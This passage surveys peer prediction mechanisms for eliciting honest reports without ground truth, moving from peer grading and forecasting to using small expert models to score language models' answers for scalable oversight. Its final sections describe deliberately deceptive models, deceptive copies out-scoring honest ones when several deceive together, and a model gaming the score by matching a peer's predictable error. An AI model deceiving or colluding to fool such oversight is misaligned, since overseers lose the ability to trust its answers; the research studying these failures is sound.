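A more serious difficulty arises when there are more than two possible answers. Two graders who mark essays from one to five will often differ by a single point, so when the first gives a one, the second is more likely than usual to give a two. If both report one whenever they think the essay deserves a one or a two, they agree more often, and the subtraction doesn't fully cancel the gain. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, looked for this pattern in 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The original rule was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three.

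In Shnayder and colleagues' version, the designer counts two grades as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. A one and a two then count as a match, so graders gain nothing by merging them into one grade. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more than honesty under this rule, and that ignoring the essays earns zero. The designer must know which grades tend to occur together, but she can estimate this from the reports if there are many tasks. She uses each half of the tasks to set the scores for the other half, so that graders can't improve their own scoring table.

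This method loses some detail. If "ape" and "monkey" tend to occur with exactly the same answers from other people, a person who labels every ape a monkey earns the same reward as one who tells them apart. In about half of the 104 course questions that Shnayder and colleagues examined, no two grades were interchangeable in this way.

### Why distorting a report cannot help

Kong and Schoenebeck found a more general reason why these subtractions work. They would pay each rater for the mutual information between her reports and a peer's, which is a measure of how much one set of reports reveals about the other. To calculate it, the designer compares how often each pair of reports occurs with how often it would occur if the two raters' reports were unrelated:

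| Pair of reports | Actual frequency | Frequency if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both h | 0.4625 | 0.4225 |
| Both l | 0.1625 | 0.1225 |
| First h, second l | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |
| First l, second h | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |

Each of the four gaps is 0.04, and half their sum is 0.08, the same payment as before. Other measures of the distance between the two columns give other mechanisms, including one based on Claude Shannon's original logarithmic definition of mutual information.

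A rater can't increase any of these measures by processing what she knows. She can merge her signals, ignore them or add random errors, but she can't make her report reveal more about her peer's signal than her own signal did. If she reports h after half of her bad experiences, the payment falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and her honest peer loses as much as she does. Honesty is therefore at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other raters do, when there are enough questions to measure the frequencies accurately. Kong and Schoenebeck assumed an unlimited number of questions. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) pursues the same guarantee with a limited number.

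The original mechanism is closely related. A rater who forecasts her peer's report from the prior alone expects a logarithmic score of −0.647, while an honest rater expects −0.632. The difference, 0.015, is the Shannon mutual information between the two raters' honest reports. But Miller and colleagues' designer calculates the forecasts from a fixed prior, so raters can profit by all reporting h more often than that prior implies. If the designer instead calculates the comparison from the reports themselves, it changes with them, and constant reports earn nothing.

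### A feature that everyone can see

All these proofs assume that a rater learns only one thing about each item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that a student who glances at an essay can see how long it is, how neat the layout is and whether the grammar is poor. She can use any of these to coordinate with other graders without reading the essay carefully.

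Suppose graders judge essays as accurately as raters judge products in the running example, and half of the essays are long. If everyone calls the long ones good and the short ones bad, two graders always agree about the same essay and agree half the time about different ones. They earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than six times what they would earn by reporting honestly. This rule can't pay more than that when there are two possible answers, so even graders who never disagreed about quality couldn't do better. Paying for mutual information in general doesn't solve the problem, because one grader's report still reveals the other's, even though it reveals nothing about the essay's quality.

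Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown turned this into an impossibility result. It covers any rule that bases payments on the reports alone, without knowledge of how the signals are distributed. If careful evaluation takes effort and observing some simpler feature takes none, then for any such rule there is a situation in which every rater prefers an equilibrium of reporting the simpler feature. The proof needs only a feature whose pattern across raters exactly matches that of honest judgements. The designer can't tell the two apart, so she pays the same for both, and raters who report the feature avoid the work of evaluating carefully.

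The result doesn't show that this happens in every situation. Shnayder and colleagues had discussed the same danger and shown that their mechanism resists it if the intended signal earns more than any alternative could. In the example, a feature found in one essay in fifty would earn only about 0.04, half as much as honesty. But a designer would have to know about every feature that graders might use, and still pay enough to cover the effort of reading.

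Graders in a large class may also find it hard to settle on the same feature, but Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that they may still reach similar grades if they combine several superficial features. They make this point in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a summary of their 2019 journal article. Waggoner and Chen proved that output agreement can lead people to report what is common knowledge among them, meaning what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. That works well for labelling a picture of a dog, but an essay's length is closer to common knowledge than its quality is, so graders may converge on length.

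### Checking some of the answers

A teacher can usually grade a few essays herself. In a spot check, she compares a randomly chosen report with her own grade and pays the grader for agreeing with it. For the reports she doesn't check, she can base the payment on peer prediction or pay a flat amount. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that the flat payment can require fewer checks.

If unchecked reports earn flat pay, a grader has a reason to read the essay when the chance of a check, multiplied by what careful reading adds to her score when checked, exceeds the effort of reading. Suppose that effort is equivalent to 0.02 points, a trusted evaluation is as informative as another honest grade, and length is unrelated to quality. The teacher scores each checked report by its agreement with the trusted evaluation, minus the agreement expected by chance, so honesty earns 0.08 and reporting length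 earns nothing. The teacher must therefore check at least 0.02 / 0.08, or a quarter, of the reports. What other graders do makes no difference, because no grader's pay depends on another's report.

Suppose she scores the unchecked reports by the multi-task rule instead. Honest graders earn 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 after the cost of reading. Graders who all report length earn 0.5 on every unchecked report, so she must check 88 percent of reports before honesty pays as well as reporting length. If she raises all the payments together, the cost of reading matters less, and with flat pay the required share of checks falls towards zero. With the multi-task rule it never falls below 84 percent, because most of the checking is needed to offset the incentive to report length that the peer scores created.

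Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared flat pay with every peer-prediction rule they knew of that doesn't require the designer to know the prior, and proved that flat pay never needs more checks. The proof covers features that all graders see alike and that divide the items evenly among the possible grades. For some rules, it also requires a symmetric scoring formula. They report that a grading system of this kind, which two of them helped build, worked well over three years in a large class.

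The comparison holds peer prediction to a demanding standard, since honesty must pay everyone at least as well as any other equilibrium. A designer who is confident that each rater will be honest if the others are may need no checks. The researchers also count only the checks and ignore the cost of the payments, which is reasonable for course marks but less so for wages.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had come to the opposite conclusion about spot checks, which they considered too wasteful for large crowdsourcing projects, where a designer can verify only a tiny fraction of the answers. They also proved that under their mechanism, even a small chance of meeting a trustworthy rater on each task makes honest effort essentially the only equilibrium. But in their model a rater who makes no effort can only guess, so she has no easily noticed feature of the task that other raters could also report.

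De Alfaro and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2015 that needs few checks. They arrange students in a tree. The teacher checks those at the top, and each lower layer earns marks by agreeing with the layer above. If the checks make the top layer honest, the second layer does best to be honest too, and so on down the tree. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but each student has to know which layer she is in.

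## Can forecasts and the answers of AI systems be scored this way?

Spot checks don't work for a forecast about the year 2100, because nobody can check it in time to pay the forecaster. Other forecasts never resolve. If a government orders people to wear masks during a pandemic, no one will observe how many would have died without the order.

Forecasts of deaths with and without a mask order can be misleading about whether the order would save lives. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain that governments are most likely to order masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may predict more deaths with the order even if she thinks that masks save lives. They instead ask her to suppose that the government acts immediately and everything else stays the same. No real event can settle that forecast, so they score it against other people's forecasts.

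### Forecasting other people's forecasts

In reciprocal scoring, the designer recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into two separate teams, and pays each one for predicting the other team's median forecast. Lehmann calls this output agreement in groups, and it has the same weaknesses as ordinary output agreement. If forecasters were asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all answer zero or copy a figure from a quick search, and no one would gain by being the only one to answer differently. Karger and colleagues reply that working hard is the only equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the work and that all who do it will reach the same answer.

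Forecasters may also shift their answers towards what everyone already believes. In the product example, a rater who saw l gives type H a probability of 0.214. But her peer may have seen h, so she expects the peer's estimate to average 0.45 and does best to submit that number. The formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this only by assuming that forecasters have no prior opinion to shift towards. In practice, its designers rely on large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of discovering an obscure article, the whole team has only a 0.5 percent chance of missing it.

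Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters" who had excelled in earlier tournaments. A control group could win the same prizes by lottery. The median error was 0.53 standard deviations below the control group's average in the accuracy group, 0.52 below in the panel-matching group, and 0.34 below in the control group itself. Rewarding accuracy worked slightly better on a stricter measure that covered each participant's whole range of estimates.

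However, these participants were predicting the experts' answers rather than one another's, and the superforecasters in the study were competing for their own accuracy prizes. Lehmann therefore considers the experiment closer to proxy scoring, in which the designer applies an ordinary scoring rule to a trusted estimate of the truth. The experiment doesn't show what happens when both teams could settle on the same low-effort answer.

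In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated American Covid-19 deaths under eleven policies and two combinations of policies. Karger and colleagues say that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. Lehmann replies that the true effects are unobservable, so the study only demonstrates how to run such a tournament. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes the same method for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival.

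### Choosing a better-informed peer

A forecaster has less reason to shade her answer if the person she must predict knows much more than she does. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market on this idea. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The designer then treats the last forecast, r, as if it were the truth. Someone who moved the market's forecast from p to q receives

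r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

Anyone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing. But each forecaster influences those who come after her, and she might exaggerate to push them towards certainty, which raises the payment for agreeing with them. The designer prevents this by paying the last few forecasters a flat fee, so that everyone else has enough successors with fresh evidence to outweigh her influence. In the product example, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula guarantees honesty once about 30 raters follow, so the designer must pay about 30 flat fees.

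The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters share a common prior and that their evidence is independent given the truth, so two of them err together only by coincidence. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment and call for one. *Self-resolving information markets* describes a laboratory study in which people traded in much the same way whether or not the real outcome would settle the market, but that doesn't establish that this payment rule works.

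### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, use an ordinary peer's report as a stand-in for the truth and correct for its errors. Let S₁ be the score that a forecast would earn if the event happened, and S₀ the score if it didn't. Let e₁ be the share of events that happen but that the stand-in reports as "no", and e₀ the share that don't happen but that it reports as "yes". The designer pays:

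- [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the stand-in is "yes";
- [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if it is "no".

Suppose e₁ is 20 percent, e₀ is 10 percent and a forecaster gives the event a probability of 0.7. Under a quadratic rule that pays 1 minus the squared error, she would earn 0.91 if the event happened and 0.51 if it didn't. The corrected payments are 1.024 for a "yes" and 0.453 for a "no". If the event happens, she receives an average of 0.8 × 1.024 + 0.2 × 0.453, which is again 0.91. If it doesn't, she receives an average of 0.51. She therefore has the same reason to be honest as if the designer knew the outcome.

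The designer can estimate the error rates from many similar questions by counting how often one, two or three randomly chosen forecasters all answer "yes". She must also know whether more than half of the events happen to tell honest reports from inverted ones. If the estimates show that the peers' reports contain no information, everyone earns zero. Otherwise, honesty is a forecaster's best policy whatever the others do, as long as there are enough questions and each forecaster uses the same strategy on every question.

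In an earlier version, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) calculated these scores for more than 1,000 people who had forecast over 100 geopolitical events. The scores came close to those based on the actual outcomes. Using 14 sets of forecasts, Liu and colleagues later found that their scores measured accuracy better than other peer-prediction methods did. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the technique to forecasts about scientific claims, giving more weight to people with higher scores. Scores for existing forecasts can show who is accurate, but not whether paying people based on their scores would make them more honest.

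The method also needs forecasters' mistakes to be independent. When people judged skin lesions, Liu and Chen estimated error rates of 13 and 29 percent, but the true rates were 29 and 43 percent. Shared mistakes would explain the gap, because they make people agree more often, and the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Language models have the same problem because they are trained on much of the same text.

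### Scoring one model by another's answer

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot reliably judge. Developers often ask a second model to rate a model's answers, but a capable model can mislead a weaker judge. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction instead. They adapt a mechanism that Schoenebeck and Yu designed for three people answering one question.

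Two models, A and B, answer the same question independently. A third model, called the expert although it may be far smaller, calculates how probable B's exact answer is. It then receives A's answer as well and calculates the probability again. A's score is

ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, A earns 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, A loses 0.69. Real answers are hundreds of words long, including the reasoning, so their probabilities are tiny and the score is the sum of small gains and losses over the whole text. The expert also receives three earlier questions with both models' answers, which help it work out how the two models' answers are related. It never has to assess whether an answer is right.

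Every model takes both roles with every other model, and the designer can rank the models by their average scores. She can also train a model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one.

If everyone is honest and shares a prior, the average score is the mutual information between the two models' answers, which distorting the answers can't increase. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when priors are shared, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. They also prove that when priors differ within limits, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts and their priors come from the same population.

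In these theorems, a model is "honest" if it reports its private "personal answer" unchanged, even if that answer is false. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception is honest when it repeats that misconception.

### Recovering truthfulness

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, using the known answers only to check the results. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked using an expert model with only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

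That is strong evidence that a very small model can provide a useful training signal. But the answers came from four copies of Llama, and only one was instructed to deceive, so most of the peers were honest from the start.

The researchers also measured how well the scores distinguished honest models from deceptive ones without further training. Ratings by a judge were worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction generally improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a small expert cannot solve the problem itself and depends heavily on the answer it receives, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one does more damage.

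The pattern has exceptions. When two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same questions, one honestly and one deceptively, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert gave the honest copy the higher score only 44 percent of the time. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert did so 81 percent of the time when the copies were of a much smaller model. A designer therefore can't choose an expert by size alone. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers, which again requires some trusted evaluations.

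### Where the scores fail

Distinguishing honest models from deceptive ones is easier than telling which answers are correct. The next table shows how closely the scores of individual answers correlated with correctness, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ratings by a judge |
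|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, answers that scored higher were less likely to be correct. A judge of the same size did better than peer prediction with any expert. Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low when the outcome is either right or wrong, and that the correlation rises to 0.50 when they average scores and accuracy by subject. Neither point explains why the correlation turned negative with the largest expert. In these tests, peer prediction was useful mainly when no competent judge was available.

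The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. If so, the method is least reliable on contested questions, where overseers may also find it hardest to agree on an answer.

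The scores can also reward deception when it is common. In one test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. In that test, a single copy that switched from deception to honesty would still have raised its own score overall. The theorems guarantee no more than this, because they only consider one model changing its behavior alone, so they don't rule out models gaining by deceiving together.

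### Is predicting a peer the same as being right?

Models can agree without coordinating. If several have learned the same error from the same websites, each one's answer helps to predict the others', and the score rewards this just as it rewards agreement on the truth. They may also share habits of style unrelated to the question, which could serve the same purpose as the length of a student's essay. Liu and colleagues assume that forecasters' evidence is independent in order to exclude such "side information". They say that if respondents have side information, no mechanism can guarantee honest predictions without access to the truth.

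Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method only rewards similarity to an honest majority. They mixed models from three developers, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and small experts still worked best. They found the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Similarity to a majority therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the test doesn't address misconceptions that models from different developers may share.

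A more capable model might know both the truth and what its peers will get wrong. Suppose the question is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the expert gives B a 70 percent chance of answering Philadelphia. The expert raises this to 90 percent if A answers Philadelphia and lowers it to 50 percent if A correctly answers Harrisburg. When A can tell that B will answer Philadelphia, A scores 0.25 for giving the same wrong answer and −0.34 for giving the right one. The theorems exclude this case because, like the original mechanism, they assume that a model knows nothing about its peers beyond what its personal answer implies.

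Qiu and colleagues argue that better-informed answers should score higher, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This holds only if the answer helps the expert anticipate those errors, which a correct solution alone may not do.

Other researchers have used agreement among models without a separate expert. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes a system in which one model generates answers and several others evaluate them. Each evaluator's score depends on its peers' evaluations. The paper proves that each evaluator does best to report its judgement truthfully, whatever the others do, and reports better results without retraining. So far the method covers only factual questions. As with the personal answers above, an evaluator can truthfully report a mistaken judgement.

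A method that uses only one model provides evidence that predictability can lead to good answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces an algorithm that searches for a set of labels, such as "true" or "false" for many statements, that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. The assistant performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision.

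Every label here comes from the same model, so there are no independent witnesses. According to the paper, the search brings out concepts, such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, that the model had already learned from its original training text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this into a theory that also covers debate, in which models argue against each other. In this theory, all these methods look for the set of answers to which the original model assigns the highest joint probability. This favours simple, consistent patterns over arbitrary ones, which can improve accuracy when the truth is the simplest pattern that the model has learned. Consistency gives no reason to reject a misconception that fits the training text equally well.
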